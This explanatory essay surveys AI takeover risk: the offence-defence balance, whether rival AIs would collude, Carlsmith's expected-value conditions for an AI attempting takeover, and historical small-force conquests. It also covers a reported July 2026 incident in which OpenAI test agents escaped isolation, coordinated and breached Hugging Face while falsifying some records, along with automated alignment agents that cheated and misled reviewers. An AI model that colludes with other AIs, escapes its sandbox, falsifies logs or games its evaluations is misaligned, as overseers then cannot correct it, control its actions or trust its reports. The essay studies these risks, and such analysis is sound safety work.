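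His argument challenges Christiano's reply even if alignment is solved, because a solution doesn't help with AI whose developers didn't use it. The majority might own more and better AI but still be unwilling to let it inspect private data centres or shut down other people's systems. But public attitudes could change quickly after a serious attack, if it left people able to respond.

### The offence-defence balance

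How much a majority's wealth protects it depends on the offence-defence balance, which is the cost of attacking compared with the cost of defending. A side with 99 per cent of resources could afford defences 99 times as expensive as a rival's attack if it spent everything on them. In practice people also want other things, such as housing, medical care and holidays. If humans spend 1 per cent of their resources on defence and the AI spends everything it has on attacking, their budgets are almost equal, so the defence has to be about as cheap as the attack.

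Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage depends on the kind of attack. Engineers have proved mathematically that seL4, a small operating system core, is free of large classes of flaws, so even a very clever attacker can't exploit flaws of those kinds. Nobody can prove that a population would survive every possible disease, and preventing a pandemic takes different skills from starting one. The critic who told the story about the cowboys thought that current technology strongly favoured attackers. He guessed that a group with even 0.25 per cent of the world's resources would have a high chance of defeating everyone else, but gave no calculation.

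In the darker ending of the forecast *AI 2027*, the United States and China hand power to an AI called Consensus-1, which builds a robot economy and then kills humanity with biological weapons. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in a 2025 response that in this story, AI's ability to destroy grows enormously while everyone else's ability to protect themselves hardly improves. He argued that the same technical progress could bring cleaner indoor air, faster detection of new diseases and software with far fewer flaws. People could also have AI on their own devices to help them recognise manipulation.

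Buterin didn't think these defences would succeed automatically. One of his conditions was that local authorities, human or AI, run physical security and that Consensus-1 not control all of them. He thought governments might choose a mixture of local and open-source systems, or might get lazy and all depend on one supplier.

A defender of the *AI 2027* scenario accepted that such measures might stop a single attack from killing everyone, but doubted they could win the war that followed. France might have a power grid that no AI could break into and still lose to an army of robots made by the world's two largest economies. Police forces with separate AI systems would probably lose to a national military too. The defenders' share of the world's factories matters as much as the quality of their defences, so Buterin's argument is most convincing if the misaligned AI does not already control a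 large economy.

The obvious remedy is to use several companies' AI within the military, so that no one system commands all of it. Another participant in the discussion agreed that the United States could do this but expected it not to, because it would slow the country in its race with China. Officials in the scenario would also have already decided by then that the AI was aligned, and the AI would be superhumanly good at persuading them to keep believing this.

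### Whether rival AIs would collude

Using several AI suppliers protects people only if the different systems don't join forces. Critics told Karnofsky that a balance of power among companies and governments would prevent any takeover. He answered on Cold Takes that this balance wouldn't help if AIs everywhere had different goals from humans and were willing to coordinate, because the contest would then be between all AIs and all humans.

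People arguing over Buterin's response disagreed about how likely this was. One asked why a misaligned AI would make a deal with other AIs rather than with people. A single informer could expose the rest, and people could promise it a reward, backed by courts and laws they already wanted to preserve. AIs planning to seize power by lying and breaking the law would have less reason to trust one another, just as revolutionaries often turn on each other after they win.

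Another participant accepted that humans could make good offers but doubted that they would. An AI that wanted a large share of the universe's resources would need a credible promise of something enormous, and people probably wouldn't give it one. An AI content with much less would be easier to pay, since a few individuals could offer it money without asking everyone else. Conspirators might also not need to trust each other if each kept some power over the others after the takeover.

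People would also have to recognise a genuine informer. If several AIs far more intelligent than humans accused one another of treachery, people might be unable to tell which was right. The other side replied that some evidence would be easy to understand, such as records of an AI trying to copy itself out of a company's control.

A critic of Karnofsky's essay argued that any means by which AIs can find and trust each other may also help the people overseeing them. If AIs plot by email, for example, an overseer can pose as an AI and ask about the plan. The critic thought stories of AI takeover often overlooked this and treated coordination among AIs as easy and oversight as hard. The argument is weaker for many copies of one model, because they have the same training and goals and may know what the others will do without asking.

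### When an AI would attempt a takeover

An AI that could win a war might still prefer not to start one. Carlsmith later developed a framework for when a rational AI would attempt a takeover. The AI must be able to make and carry out long plans, and must care about results that power would help it achieve. It must also care about results far enough in the future, since an AI that only wants to deliver coffee within five minutes would gain nothing from a takeover that takes a year.

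Whether it tries then depends on its chance of success and how it values the possible results. Let *B* be the value it places on its best peaceful option, *S* the value of a successful takeover and *F* the value of a failed one. If the AI objects to lying or killing, we subtract that from *S*. In a simple version of the framework, where the AI maximises its expected value, it attempts a takeover if its chance of success is greater than

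(*B* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

The values in this table are invented to show how much the answer can vary:

| The AI's situation | *B* | *S* | *F* | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace is fairly good and takeover much better | 60 | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| Takeover is only slightly better than peace | 60 | 65 | 0 | about 92% |
| It expects people to shut it down soon | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10% |
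| A failed attempt would cost it little | 60 | 100 | 50 | 20% |
| It strongly objects to the methods | 60 | 50 | 0 | no chance is high enough |

Carlsmith pointed out that older arguments about AI risk often assume that an AI could take over very easily and in many ways. An AI certain of success would attempt a takeover for even the smallest gain. In Bostrom's example, an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it really made one. Having many routes to power also makes an AI's scruples less likely to prevent a takeover. An AI that refuses to lie, for example, may find a plan that involves nothing it counts as lying.

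An AI that has only a few ways to take power and a moderate chance of success has to weigh what it could lose by trying. Training that gives it even a rough aversion to deceiving people might then rule out every plan it has. Such training helps most with AIs that are powerful enough to be useful but not powerful enough to win easily.

The chance of success also depends on what other AIs do. Suppose an AI will rebel only if it has at least a 60 per cent chance of success, and that its chance is 5 per cent alone but 70 per cent if thousands of others join it. It behaves well for years, then rebels as soon as it expects the others to do so. These numbers illustrate Karnofsky's comparison with revolutions. Good behaviour by isolated AIs is therefore weak evidence of how they would act together.

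### Small forces that conquered large states

Small groups have sometimes taken over much larger societies. In a 2020 essay, Kokotajlo discussed three conquerors from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Between 1507 and 1515, Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, which gave Portugal a powerful position in Indian Ocean trade, although his forces rarely numbered more than a few thousand. Kokotajlo argued that fairly modest advantages in technology and experience had been enough, so an AI might not need to be vastly superior to take over.

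These conquerors relied on local allies. Cortés had tens of thousands at the siege of Tenochtitlan, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. In 1520, when his force was smaller, the city's inhabitants had driven him out and killed hundreds of his men. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war and recruited peoples who resented Inca rule. In each war, a large coalition won and a small group within it ended up in charge.

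Disease also contributed heavily to the Aztec and Inca defeats. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520, killing the new emperor and a large part of the population before the final siege. An epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac a few years before Pizarro captured Atahualpa, and his death led to the civil war. Afonso did not benefit from disease in this way, since the peoples around the Indian Ocean had long been exposed to the same diseases as Europeans. His conquests are therefore better evidence for Kokotajlo's argument, but they were also more limited. He controlled ports and sea routes, not the large inland states of India, and he too had local allies.

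Famous conquests are also a biased sample. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four members of his expedition eventually reached Mexico City. Someone who studied every small expedition of the period would find that superior weapons often weren't enough.

An AI's position would differ from Cortés's in ways that help both sides. The Spaniards could get ships and soldiers from a homeland that the Aztecs couldn't attack, whereas an AI would start on hardware that people own. But an AI could copy itself, and people might have put it in charge of their army and economy before the war began. The most useful lesson is probably about allies. Tlaxcala's leaders had sensible reasons to help Cortés against a nearby enemy, and they could not know that Spain would end up ruling them as well. A government losing a war might accept a misaligned AI's help for much the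 same reason. The AI's numbers in Lanchester's model would then be very different from those it started with.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The clearest recent evidence about how AI systems coordinate comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to isolate them. Some of the agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and a technical report from OpenAI describe the incident.

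OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the tests. According to METR, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. The developers had meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents assigned each other work and developed rules for avoiding conflicts. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods.

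METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. The agents don't seem to have been seeking power. Most of those that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes nobody had noticed. Carlsmith applied his framework mainly to takeovers, but it fits this case well. An agent that is certain to fail by following the rules has almost nothing to lose by breaking them, so even a small chance of success makes cheating worthwhile.

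OpenAI took longer to trace the attack to its agents than the agents took to carry it out. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether its own data had been affected. It connected the attack to its agents only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so while dealing with the attack.

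In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen agents exchanging messages and getting forbidden internet access. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the same kind of test, but they decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July they found a serious compromise of an internal service and took it offline, then resumed the tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. This supports Karnofsky's doubt that warning signs are enough, even though these agents were not waiting for the right moment to revolt.

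The agents gained a good deal of access but little that would help them keep power. They obtained administrator-level control of some of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private collections of code. One tried to change Hugging Face's source code, but the change never reached the software the company runs. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared connected to the tests. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or its products.

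The incident weakens the claim that AI agents would find it too hard to coordinate without human help. It is weaker evidence on whether rival systems would collude, since all the agents came from one company, used only two models and mostly had the same goal. The agents also left investigators a long record, but METR found some falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the activity records it evaluated. Its three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI tools, which often made mistakes, to analyse so much material.

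OpenAI had also removed some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. It says the monitoring it uses for public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. The incident therefore isn't a fair test of the best available defences. But companies have to test dangerous abilities somewhere, and their most capable models run first on internal systems.

The Hugging Face attack was not an isolated case. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes an earlier METR report on 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and notes that Anthropic had reported agents escaping their test environments too. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the METR investigation, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she personally considered the attack a major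 warning shot, and possibly the last one people get.

Agreement was unusually easy here because a single American company owned the agents and cooperated with the American company they had attacked. Schneier suggests that a Chinese model would have caused an international crisis. Governments might then have spent the first days arguing over whether the attack was deliberate while the agents kept running.

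OpenAI acted quickly once it knew what had happened. It stopped the tests on 20 July, and by 25 July it had ended all training and use of the internal model that drove the attack. The agents had no copies running on hidden servers and no human allies to protect them, so the majority could stop the minority much as Christiano expected. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down every workload using that family of models, but it found one more on 29 July.

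## Whether alignment research done by AI could finish in time

OpenAI could switch off the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they were running on machines it controlled. Humans would need aligned AI of similar ability to defend against a misaligned system that nobody could switch off, and nobody yet knows how to build such AI reliably. The main hope of building it in time is alignment research in which AI systems do much or most of the work. Thousands of AI systems working around the clock might do in months what would take people years. If they finished before any misaligned system could take over, the human majority could defend its share of influence in the way Christiano described.

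Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, treats the question as a contest between two feedback loops. In one, AI helps developers build more capable AI. In the other, AI helps them make AI safe, which lets them use more capable AI for the next round of safety work. Carlsmith wants AI labour to help developers build more capable systems safely and judge how dangerous a system is, and to help society hold back development when the danger is too great.

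### A race with invented numbers

Suppose that aligning highly capable AI needs 10 years of research at the pace of human researchers, and that building AI able to take over the world needs 20. These numbers, like the speeds in the table, are illustrations, not estimates.

| What AI does to the two kinds of research | Alignment ready after | Takeover possible after | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
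| Nothing | 10 years | 20 years | alignment |
| Makes both ten times as fast | 1 year | 2 years | alignment |
| Makes capability research ten times as fast and alignment research three times | 3.3 years | 2 years | takeover |
| Makes both ten times as fast, and a discovery saves 12 years of capability research | 1 year | 0.8 years | takeover |
| Makes both ten times as fast, but starts helping with alignment 15 months late | 2.1 years | 2 years | takeover |
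| Makes both ten times as fast, except for a fifth of alignment research that people must do at their own pace | 2.8 years | 2 years | takeover |

If alignment needs *A* years of work and goes *a* times as fast, while the ability to take over needs *C* years of work and goes *c* times as fast, alignment comes first when

*A*/*a* < *C*/*c*.

If alignment research has half as much work left as capability research, it needs more than half the speed-up to finish first.

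A sudden jump in capability, as in premise 4, reduces the work left before AI becomes dangerous, but not the work left on alignment. The discovery in the table brings the danger forward from two years to less than ten months, while alignment still takes a year. Alignment might take longer if the discovery leads to a kind of AI on which the existing alignment methods don't work.

Even if alignment research finishes first, speeding up research leaves less time to adopt the solution. If alignment and capabilities research both go ten times as fast, a ten-year lead for alignment shrinks to one year. Developers everywhere would have to adopt the solution within that year, and faster research doesn't make companies and legislatures work ten times as fast.

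METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. This measurement is rough, but the speed of alignment research is much harder to measure, because researchers disagree about how much of the problem any one result solves.

### Why alignment research might speed up less

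Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that people have a real chance of automating this research safely but could fail in many ways. His intermediate goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can do alignment research as well as the best human experts. He would start with empirical research, where experiments give clear feedback. For example, if an AI proposed a training method to make a model lie less, people could measure how often the model lies. Conceptual research is harder to check. If an AI argues that some design will stay safe once it is far more intelligent than its overseers, nobody can test that conclusion without building the system they are worried about.

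A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that this problem favours capability research. Developers can ultimately judge capability by fairly objective results, such as how much money an AI earns or, later, how many chips and how much electricity the economy produces. For alignment, they have to rely on human judgement, which may be wrong. They can also try again after a failed attempt to make AI more capable, whereas a failure of alignment could be permanent. The reader concluded that capability research may be inherently easier to automate, in which case no amount of work on automating alignment would remove the difference.

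This is a good reason to expect the speeds to differ, but we can't infer from it by how much. In the race above, alignment still comes first if capability research goes ten times as fast and alignment research six times. The outcome depends on how much of alignment research has to wait for people. If AI systems write a thousand research papers a week and human experts can check only ten, progress depends mostly on how fast the experts can check them.

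People could have AI do the checking too, but the AI may be misaligned. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan that begins with building AI agents for empirical alignment work and confirming that they are not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A scheming AI researcher could work hard on capabilities and hold back its best ideas on alignment, or hand over a method with a flaw that only it knows about.

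An AI can also produce bad alignment research without scheming. It might have learned to write papers that reviewers like, or it might share the blind spots of the people who trained it. People would miss these errors on tasks they can't supervise well. A false solution could be worse than a late one, because people who believed it would stop looking for another and might give the next system more power.

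The usual way around this difficulty is to use AI capable enough to help but too weak to defeat its overseers. Carlsmith calls the range of capability that developers can safely reach the "safety range." A critic in the comments on *AI for AI safety* accepted a single scale of capability as a simplification, but objected that an AI's safety obviously depends on much else. An AI could become very good at breaking into computers while still poor at alignment research, which would make it dangerous before it was useful. Carlsmith also accepted that if today's methods cannot automate sophisticated research, some assumptions of his analysis could fail for the methods that replace them.

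Every developer who used an aligned AI would still bring the danger closer if the AI helped them much more with building its successor than with making that successor safe.

Alignment and capability research also go at different speeds because researchers at the same company compete for computing hardware. However, if alignment starts with very little computing, giving it more can speed it up a lot while slowing capability research only slightly. Suppose a company uses 90 per cent of its research computing for capability and 10 per cent for alignment, and that the speed of each is proportional to its computing. In the case where capability research goes ten times as fast and alignment research three times, the company moves a tenth of its total research computing from capability to alignment. Alignment research now goes six times as fast and finishes after 20 months instead of 40. Capability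 research slows by a ninth, so the danger arrives after 27 months instead of 24. Real research has diminishing returns, so doubling the computing would probably help less than this.

### The experiment with automated alignment researchers

The most direct test of the hope so far is the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, most of which took place at Anthropic. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to run agents that tried to correct bad behaviour in small language models that anyone can download. They chose ten kinds of failure:

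- giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- complying with a harmful request disguised by a trick
- following instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output
- taking covert or harmful actions to gain an unnecessary advantage
- stating something the model privately knows to be false
- making claims that the source provided does not support
- letting a person's demographic group affect the answer
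- revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't
- exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- answering confidently when it doesn't know

Four agents first surveyed the published research on a failure. Five others then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and scored it on three to five tests. The agents shared their results and built on one another's code. They could not just have the model imitate a stronger one. A method failed if it clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

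To score well, a method had to help on every test; one that closed 80 per cent of the gap to perfect behaviour on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and nearly always helped when another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

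For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 human researchers $150 an hour to propose their own methods. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures and could spend up to eight hours on each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

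The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers submitted a single proposal and never saw how it performed, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and kept the best, so some of the winning method's advantage would be luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's other abilities, so the agents had little to beat. Researchers with weeks to experiment might have done much better, though they would also have cost much more.

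The agents relied heavily on published research. For the first failure on the list, 98 per cent of their methods were versions of one known approach. In a single run without the survey of earlier research, the agents closed 21 per cent of the gap for that failure instead of 29. They can search quickly through variations on known ideas, which is useful, but the study is weaker evidence that they could find the new ideas that harder problems may need.

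A smaller experiment came closer to what the hope requires, because the AI doing the research was slightly weaker than the AI it was trying to align. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, it raised the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent, close to the released model's 72 per cent. However, the two models were only 2 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about seven weeks of progress at the best models' recent pace. The score also covered only the same ten failures.

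Aligning a far more capable successor would be a different task, because agents can correct only the failures that someone knows how to test for. A new system may fail in ways that earlier systems never did, or in ways that seemed too minor in them to test for. The failure that matters most here is seizing power when the attempt would succeed. It is especially hard to test for because nobody can safely give an AI a real opportunity, so an AI that behaved well until it could win would pass all ten sets of tests.

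Harder tests would also take longer. A method that trains in half an hour lets an agent try hundreds of ideas, but some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days. Chen and colleagues expect alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They also did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before relying on those improvements.

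Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of the agents that cheated resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Eight tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve their plans, for example by disguising a banned method. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating, but these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The automated monitors were also largely copies of the same model as the agents, so a flaw they shared could have gone unnoticed.

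### How much time different plans would provide

If alignment research needs more time than the race allows, someone has to provide it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five possible futures that differ in how willing governments and companies are to provide that time. The last two columns of this table apply the invented speeds from the race above to Greenblatt's figures.

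| Plan | Who provides the time | Time for safety work | Years of human-pace research at three times the speed | At ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years | 30 | 100 |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | 3 to 9 | 10 to 30 |
| C | The leading company, by using up its lead | 2 to 9 months | 0.5 to 2.3 | 1.7 to 7.5 |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing | little | little | little |
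| E | Almost nobody | none | none | none |

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements. According to Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt came second among 413 entrants in forecasting AI developments in 2025, but success at predicting next year's AI is limited evidence about an event that has never happened. The difference between the two estimates also isn't due to time alone, because a world that could agree on Plan A would probably be more careful in other ways too.

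Although Plan A is much the safest, Greenblatt thought people should mainly work on making Plans C and D go better, which gives staff and leaders at AI companies a critical role. He and a co-author later drafted advice for a responsible company under Plan C, this time assuming a lead of 1 to 12 months. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises their advice. The company would keep improving its AI until the AI could, if properly aligned, take over AI research and ongoing safety work. It would then stop increasing general capability and use most of its lead to make that AI trustworthy before handing the work over to it.

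Stopping this late lets the company use more capable AI, which can do more safety work in the same time. During a six-month lead, AI that works three times as fast as people would do a year and a half of human-pace research, and AI that works 20 times as fast would do ten years of it. But the company must keep control of increasingly capable AI that it hasn't yet aligned. Greenblatt and his co-author would stop earlier if the control methods seemed likely to fail before then. They also doubt that stopping even later would help much, since the AI would have to wait for humans to understand its results.

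After the handover, the company's AI would still have to deal with less careful competitors. If the alignment tax were low, the company could share its solution with them, producing a world with many aligned AI systems, much as premise 2 assumes. If the tax were high, competitors in a hurry would refuse the solution and probably lose control of their own AI. The company's AI would then have to outpace those competitors or find a way to stop them.

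Greenblatt and his co-author call takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome" of Plan C, and they expect real companies to do something much less reasonable than Plan C. They think companies will probably carry on until people can no longer follow what the AI is doing, rather than deliberately hand over to it.

### Slowing down to change the order

Slowing capability research can let alignment research finish in time, even if it doesn't speed up alignment research. In the race where capability research goes ten times as fast and alignment research three times, researchers have done six of the ten years of alignment work when the danger arrives. The rest would take another 16 months, so pausing capability research for that long just before the danger arrives would be enough. So would holding capability research to less than six times its normal speed from the start. In *On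 restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues that in some realistic scenarios humanity loses control or goes extinct unless people restrain development to give alignment research more time.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar case in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to advance alignment. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compared studying them to learn about dangerous AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents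 as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack could take over much of the internet.

He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. He did not propose to stop training new models. Anthropic immediately committed to having evaluators.

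Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which developers could not use a significantly more capable model to make future models more capable. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It also moved more than 100 employees from its main capability teams to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Researchers can still use a new model for safety work during the waiting period, so the model helps alignment research before it helps capabilities research, the reverse of the delay in the table above.

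Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks these delays are useful but much too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the group's model of AI progress. A 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version, if Anthropic kept to it throughout takeoff, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week training delay would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. These are middle values from wide ranges, and Lifland suspects the last one is slightly too low.

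His larger disagreement is about how much alignment work remains. He doesn't believe that developers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI doing much of the research, and he thinks making the risk very small would take many years. In the race above, the extra 16 months are enough because alignment needs only 10 years of work. If it needed 30, researchers would have 24 years of work left when the danger arrived, which would take another eight years at three times human speed.

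Lifland thinks the American lead over China is nowhere near eight years, so no American company or government could provide that much time by acting alone. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume slowly only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to protect the American lead during any slowdown by restricting sales of advanced chips to China and preventing the theft of models.

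That condition makes an agreement harder to reach. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the September proposal, and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". The two governments have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but does not slow AI development.

Other critics object to the idea of slowing AI development rather than stopping it. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared the proposal in Amodei's first essay to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe choice is to stop. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have described the proposal better than 50. His comparison is fair if nobody knows how close the danger is.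 Amodei would reply that developers can learn how close it is as they go. But Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would notice in time if it couldn't.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race leads to bad outcomes but doubts that the industry should police itself, especially on a plan from the company that is winning. Outsiders also can't easily check a voluntary slowdown. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that only Anthropic's own documents show when it had planned to start training its next model. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. Evaluators inside the company could check this if they have enough access.

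A careful company could also slow down alone and let its competitors overtake it. Greenblatt and his co-author consider this in their advice for Plan C. The company could put all its staff and computing into alignment, give the results to whoever was ahead, and show governments that it took the danger seriously enough to sacrifice its position. They think it very unlikely that a chief executive would agree to this. The competitors would also have to use the alignment methods they were given, and slowing down to do so could make them lose their new lead.
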